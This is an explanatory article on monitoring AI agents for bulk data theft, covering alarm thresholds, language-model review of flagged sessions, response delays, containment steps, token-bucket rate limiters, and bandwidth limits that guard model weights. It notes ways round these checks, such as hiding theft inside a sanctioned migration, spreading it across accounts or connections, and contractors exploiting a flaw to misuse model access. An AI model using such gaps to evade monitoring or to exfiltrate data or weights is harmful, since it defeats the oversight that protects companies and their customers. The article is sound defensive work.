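Sigma's rules mostly check single log records, and many organisations share them, so a company's exceptions for its own scheduled jobs may not last as long as the exceptions in those rules. A team can guard against the same problems by tying each exception to a credential, a time and a volume. For example, it might allow one migration agent to read up to 60,000 records between 10 p.m. on Saturday and 2 a.m. on Sunday, after which the exception expires. The detector would still raise an alarm if the agent read 90,000 records. It should also leave those four hours out of the baseline, or the migration will raise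 the agent's limit for the following weeks.

A thief who knows about the migration can hide a smaller theft inside it, so the allowance shouldn't be much larger than the migration requires.

### A second signal

A team can also require another sign of harm before it treats a burst as urgent, such as an unfamiliar destination for the data or a login from a new country. Suppose this sign accompanies 80% of harmful bursts but only 1% of the harmless ones that raise an alarm. False alarms then fall from 48 a day to about one every two days, and precision rises from 0.2% to 13%, but the share of harmful bursts caught falls from 90% to 72%.

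The improvement is smaller when one harmless cause produces both signs. If a company moves its files to a new cloud provider, its agents will copy a lot of data and send it all to an unfamiliar address.

In *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) tested combinations of signals on eight sets of alerts from existing security tools. They scored each alert in five ways, including how many alerts occurred close together on the same machine and how many different types of alert there were. They measured how well the scores ranked real alerts above false ones on the same scale that Zavrak used, where guessing gives 0.5.

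The number of alerts within about a minute scored 0.81 on average, and the number of different alert types within an hour scored 0.87. A weighted combination of all five measures scored 0.92 on data not used to choose the weights. Variety probably helps because a misconfigured program tends to trigger the same rule repeatedly, while a multi-stage attack triggers different ones.

In the set with the smallest share of real alerts, 44 of the 9,186 alerts were real. The top tenth of the combined ranking contained 43 of them, so an analyst who reviewed only that tenth would avoid nine-tenths of the work and miss one real alert. About 95% of the alerts in that tenth would still be false.

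These scores are based on alerts that other tools had already raised, so they don't directly test a count of permitted actions. Seven of the eight datasets came from test networks with simulated users, though the one from a real company gave some of the best results. The best version of the ranking also used alerts that came after the one it was scoring, which means waiting up to half an hour for the hourly signals. When Uetz and colleagues limited it to earlier alerts, the average score fell from 0.92 to 0.75.

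### Reviewing only the flagged sessions

A team can have a person or a language model read each flagged session, as in the Google service described at the start, instead of requiring a second signal. Snowflake's detector screens sessions with a light model, then uses a more capable one to assess the flagged sessions with added information such as people's roles.

If the reviewer dismisses 95% of the false alarms and passes on 90% of the real ones, the analysts see 2.4 false alarms a day instead of 48, and their work falls from 12 hours a day to 36 minutes. Precision rises to about 3%, so nearly all the alarms that reach the analysts are still false. The share of harmful bursts caught falls from 90% to 81%.

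To find out how many real cases the reviewer dismisses, the team has to check some of the dismissed sessions. Snowflake had three models independently read every session in its trials, including those the detector had judged harmless, and sent disagreements to people. A team that can't reread everything could check a random sample. It should draw mostly from sessions that came close to the limit and add some staged thefts, because harm is so rare that a sample of ordinary sessions will probably contain none.

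Reading only flagged sessions is also less intrusive than reading all of them. With the 2,000 agents, the reviewer would read about 48 sessions a day, and the detector would use only action counts from the rest.

However, the reviewer needs time to read. If the agent keeps running during the review, even a correct verdict may come too late to stop a fast script.

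## What happens after an alarm

An agent that copies 100 customer records a second takes 180,000 of them in half an hour. If the detector raises an alarm at the start of that half hour and nobody acts until the end, the alarm saves none of them. Until the thief runs out of data to copy,

records lost = rate × time until the copying stops.

The time needed to stop harmful automation includes the time for the count to reach the threshold, the log to reach the detector, a person or program to respond, and the response to take effect. At 100 records per second, these delays must total less than 100 seconds to keep the loss below 10,000 records.

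The company can also limit the rate in advance. If it enforces a cap of 1,000 records an hour evenly across the hour, it loses at most 500 records in the same half hour.

Responding faster helps little if discovery takes weeks. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used them outside their assigned work. The access stayed open for several weeks, until Anthropic learned of it from an outside tip in April 2026. Anthropic then contained it within 90 minutes, so a faster response would hardly have shortened the total exposure.

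### Reading logs afterwards or holding the next action

A detector that works from logs sees each action only after it has happened. AWS's *Announcing CloudTrail Insights* says the service delivers most alarms within 30 minutes. In the post's example, dated November 2019, an account that normally launched one server about every eight hours launched six in a minute. The burst lasted only that minute, so a response to the alarm would probably have come too late to stop any of it.

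In this case that didn't matter, because the post's author investigated and found that AWS's autoscaling, which adds and removes servers automatically, had worked as intended. If software had responded to the alarm by revoking autoscaling's permissions, the company might have run short of servers.

Google's agent detector also runs alongside the agent without delaying the request it is analysing, according to Help Net Security. A developer can add code that checks the detector's findings and, if the severity and probability are high enough, blocks later tool calls or halts a later turn of the conversation. Help Net Security doesn't report how long a finding takes to appear. If it took three minutes, an agent making one catalogue call a second would have copied 18,000 of the 50,000 items by then.

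The alternative is a check that holds each call until it has compared the count with the limit. With a limit of 60 calls an hour, it would refuse the 61st catalogue call, after the agent had copied 6,000 items. A detector with a 30-minute delay would respond only after the agent had copied all 50,000, because the script finishes in under nine minutes.

However, harmless calls also have to wait for this check. Looking up a count typically takes milliseconds, which hardly matters to an agent that makes a request every eight seconds. Having a language model read the session before each call could take several seconds. The company also has to decide whether to block or allow calls when the check breaks down. Blocking them all stops every agent from working, but allowing them gives a thief a reason to break the check.

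Many companies already use data loss prevention software, which monitors channels such as email and cloud storage for sensitive data leaving the organisation. Cloud Security Alliance's *DLP in the AI Era* (2026) surveyed 433 IT and security professionals. Among those who had experienced data loss, only 16% said this software had blocked their most significant incident before data left. IT Brew's *Is data leak prevention built for AI?* reports that the software caught just over a third of incidents after the data had left.

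The 16% probably understates how often the software works, because a leak it blocks in time is unlikely to become anyone's most significant incident. The survey's sponsor, Jazz, also sells a replacement for conventional data loss prevention. The survey doesn't isolate rate-based alarms, so it can't show how often those come too late. But according to the survey, false alarms and pressure from the business limit how strictly companies can enforce their rules, which is one reason they hold back from blocking.

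### Responses from mild to severe

A company can choose a milder response than blocking the activity at every alarm. The table assumes that an agent is reading 100 records a second when the alarm goes off and that an analyst needs 30 minutes to decide whether the activity is harmful.

| Response | Records lost while the analyst decides | Cost if the alarm is false |
|---|---|---|
| Record more detail | 180,000 | Storage, privacy and the analyst's time |
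| Slow to 1,000 records an hour | 500 | Heavy jobs almost stop |
| Ask for approval | None, unless the approver agrees | The job waits for an answer |
| Pause the session | None from that session | The job stops for half an hour |
| Revoke the credentials | None through those credentials | Every job that uses them stops |

Recording more detail, such as the full inputs and outputs of each call, helps investigators work out which customers' records the thief took, so the company knows whom to warn. It does not prevent any loss, and if the alarm is false, the company has collected details of somebody's ordinary work without any benefit.

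Slowing the agent causes little disruption when its normal work is light. A cap of 1,000 records an hour wouldn't affect a support agent that reads a few dozen. But a migration of 60,000 records, which takes ten minutes at full speed, would take 60 hours if nobody lifted the cap.

Asking for approval works only if the request goes to the right person. If it goes to the account that triggered the alarm, a thief using that account can approve it. The approver also needs enough information to know when to refuse. A prompt like "Allow this agent to continue?" doesn't show that the agent has just read 12,000 customer files. If a false alarm goes off at 3 a.m., the job may have to wait until someone arrives at nine.

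Some companies require approval without waiting for an alarm. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes such a rule for access to model weights, the numerical parameters of a trained AI model. An employee has to authenticate with a physical security key, give a justification and get a second person's authorisation. The permission then expires automatically. This is practical for access that few people need, but a support agent can't wait for a second person every time it opens an order.

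Pausing a session stops its activity. If the software saves the session's state, the agent can continue later from the same point. But someone who still has the credentials can open another session. Revoking the credentials prevents this.

A company using the cost-based limits from the previous section might slow an agent at 123 calls an hour and suspend it at 157. The detector would then have to count refused calls too, because otherwise an agent held to 123 successful calls an hour would never reach 157. But harmless software often retries refused calls automatically, so slowing it could push its count over 157. Counting repeated attempts at the same call only once would help.

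### Containing an agent

When an anomaly is severe enough, AWS recommends that software contain the agent automatically, in this order:

1. Save a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. Revoke its credentials by attaching a policy that denies every action to its role, the identity from which it gets its permissions.
3. Send a quarantine notice to the workflows that depend on the agent, so that they can switch to a safe fallback.

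The snapshot comes first because investigators may otherwise lose the contents of the agent's memory. AWS also recommends denying the role's permissions instead of deleting the role, so investigators can still examine it. The third step prevents one quarantined agent from causing a chain of failures. For example, an order-processing workflow might queue orders for employees when the agent that normally checks them is unavailable.

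Stopping the agent's process isn't enough, because somebody can restart it with the same identity and permissions. Many companies also run software that automatically restarts programs when they stop. A thief who has copied the credentials can use them without the original process.

Denying all permissions to an AWS role may leave the agent with access to other systems. If it also holds a token for a customer database run by another company, the team has to revoke that token separately. Some systems also issue tokens that remain valid until they expire, even after the team disables the associated account. An agent copying 100 records a second could copy 360,000 records with a token that has an hour left.

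Saving evidence before revoking access also takes time. If the agent keeps running during a 20-second snapshot, it copies another 2,000 records. A team could avoid most of this loss by holding the agent's new calls at the gateway until the snapshot is done. AWS aims to isolate agents within minutes of detection, but at this rate an agent could copy the table of 12,000 customers from the earlier example in two minutes.

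It is important to restore the agent quickly after a false alarm, but not too soon after a real one. AWS recommends a manual procedure for quarantining and restoring agents, with more than one person authorising each restoration. It also recommends testing containment every quarter. Such a test could reveal, for instance, that a fallback depends on the same credentials as the agent it replaces.

### The token bucket

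A *rate limiter* caps how fast an actor can act, whether or not anything looks suspicious. A common design is the token bucket, which holds up to C permits, called tokens, and refills at a steady rate of r tokens per unit of time. Each action uses one token. When the bucket is empty, the limiter rejects or delays the action.

The limiter doesn't need to add tokens continuously. It can store the number left and the time of the last update, and when an action arrives after a time Δt, calculate

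tokens = min(C, tokens + r · Δt).

If the result is at least 1, the limiter subtracts 1 and allows the action. In the next table, the bucket holds up to ten tokens and refills at one token a minute, and the limiter refuses calls when the bucket is empty.

| Time | Tokens available | Calls attempted | Calls allowed | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | 10 | 12 | 10 | 0 |
| 10:03 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
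| 10:05 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| 10:30 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

By 10:30, 25 minutes' worth of tokens have arrived, but the bucket holds only ten. An actor therefore can't save up tokens over a quiet weekend and use them all on Monday.

In any period of length t, the limiter allows at most C + r · t actions. Here, that is 70 calls in an hour and 1,450 in a day. The capacity allows short bursts, such as reading several orders for one customer, while the refill rate controls the long-run total. The capacity also raises the possible loss. If a bucket holds 200 tokens, refills at 1,000 an hour and uses one token per record, a thief who starts with a full bucket can take 700 records in half an hour, compared with 500 from the refill alone.

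A limiter that deducted one token per job would have let through the bulk export in the Salesforce thefts. If it deducts tokens per record instead, it may be unable to count the records until the call has run. The company can solve this by setting a maximum number of records per call, deducting tokens for that maximum in advance, and returning the unused tokens afterward.

Unlike a detector, a rate limiter needs no baseline or judgement about intent. Its limit holds even if the thief's activity looks ordinary. But unless someone configures it to report refused actions, nobody learns that an actor keeps reaching the limit.

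The effect on harmless work is often a delay. Suppose an agent that usually makes 20 calls an hour makes 75, spread evenly over the hour, and the limiter delays excess calls. With the bucket from the table, calls go through without delay for the first 40 minutes, but by the end of the hour a new call waits about five minutes. A threshold of 60 calls would have raised a false alarm instead.

A limiter doesn't prevent slow theft. A cap of 1,000 records an hour still allows 24,000 a day, so the company also needs the long-term totals described earlier. If a thief has ten accounts, each with its own cap, the thief can take ten times as much.

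### Combining a limiter with a sequential test

Schechter, Jung and Berger combined a limiter with the sequential test for failed connections because the test reacts too slowly on its own. A monitor may have to wait until a connection attempt times out, three seconds in their setup, before it can count the attempt as a failure. A fast worm can contact thousands of other machines in that time.

Their limiter gives each machine ten credits. Contacting a new address uses one credit, and a successful connection adds two. A machine with no credits can't contact new addresses, but it receives one credit after four seconds at zero. If a share θ of a machine's connection attempts succeed, each attempt changes its balance by an average of 2θ − 1. A machine that succeeds 70% of the time gains 0.4 credits per attempt, while one that succeeds 10% of the time loses 0.8.

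The limiter's ten starting credits match the number of consecutive failures the test needs to raise an alarm. With the chosen settings, each failure triples the machine's score, and the alarm limit is 19,800. Nine failures in a row bring the score to 19,683, just short of the limit, so a tenth is needed. The limiter allows those ten attempts and then holds the machine back while the results come in.

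To stop a machine from building up credits that a worm could use later, the limiter cuts any balance above ten by a third every second, but never to less than ten.

They tested the system on two traffic records from an internet provider, one covering 404 machines for about ten and a half hours in 2003 and the other covering 451 machines for 66 minutes in 2004. They compared it with an older limiter, the virus throttle, which releases about one new contact a second and quarantines a machine when too many contacts are waiting.

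| | Combined system | Virus throttle |
|---|---|---|
| Infected machines caught, out of 12 | 11 | 5 |
| Alarms about file-sharing programs | 17 | 5 |
| Other false alarms | 6 | 0 |
| Harmless machines slowed unnecessarily | 0 | 143 |
| New contacts allowed to a fast worm | 10 | 6–7 |
| New contacts allowed to two slower scanners | 10 each | 102 and 526 |

The virus throttle was slightly quicker against the fast worm but much worse against the slower scanners. It also slowed 17% of all the machines, even though the comparison counted a machine as slowed only when more than five of its contacts were waiting. The combined system's limiter held back only machines that the test also flagged.

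Only 11 of the combined system's 34 alarms concerned infected machines, a precision of 32%. If a company forbids file sharing and counts alarms about it as correct, precision rises to 82%. The detection rate may be too high, because the researchers looked for worms on machines that a detector had flagged, so the twelve infected machines they counted exclude any that both systems missed.

Three of the other six false alarms came from machines sending email, probably because they were retrying messages to servers that had been unreachable. The remaining three came from web traffic when a distant network temporarily failed. For web traffic, Schechter, Jung and Berger suggested letting users lift a quarantine by solving a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to distinguish people from programs. That would be a poor safeguard for an AI agent, since its legitimate work is automated too.

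The credit scheme also shouldn't be applied unchanged to permitted reads. An agent that copies a customer table succeeds on every call, so it would earn two credits for each one it spends, and the limiter would never stop it. A plain token bucket would stop it, because successful calls don't refill the bucket.

### Limits on data leaving a model's servers

AI companies can use a similar limit to protect model weights. Someone who steals the weights can run the model on their own computers, without the developer's safeguards. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it had introduced preliminary limits on how fast data could leave the secure systems that hold its weights. A system that detects unusual bandwidth use can block the suspicious traffic.

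The limits work because the weights are very large. Anthropic's report doesn't give their size or the limits, but suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte. At a gigabyte a second, a thief could copy them in about 17 minutes. At ten megabytes a second, it would take nearly 28 hours, which gives the security team far more time to notice. But even at that slower rate, a thief could copy a one-megabyte file of passwords in a tenth of a second, so the limit does little to protect small secrets.

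The limit has to apply to all outgoing connections together, or a thief could split the weights among a hundred of them. It also has to leave room for legitimate traffic. Anthropic said that introducing the limits had forced it to learn how data was leaving its systems, which also helped it detect and respond to threats. It expected eventually to make the limits so tight that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to take the weights before someone noticed.

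It is unclear whether these bandwidth limits still stand in 2026. In February, Anthropic (2026) completely rewrote the safety policy that had applied to the 2025 report. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) promises protections at least as rigorous as those it had in February, but says the specific tools may change. The roadmap doesn't mention the limits. Anthropic has probably kept some form of them, because dropping them without a replacement would be hard to reconcile with that promise.

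The 2025 report also said that Anthropic might eventually have to keep its weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. In May 2026, the company doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October, it had built prototypes, without matching physical security, to test how much isolation would slow its work. It also planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. A model that answers customers has to send its answers out, so even in an isolated environment it would probably need an outgoing channel with a limit on how much data it can carry.
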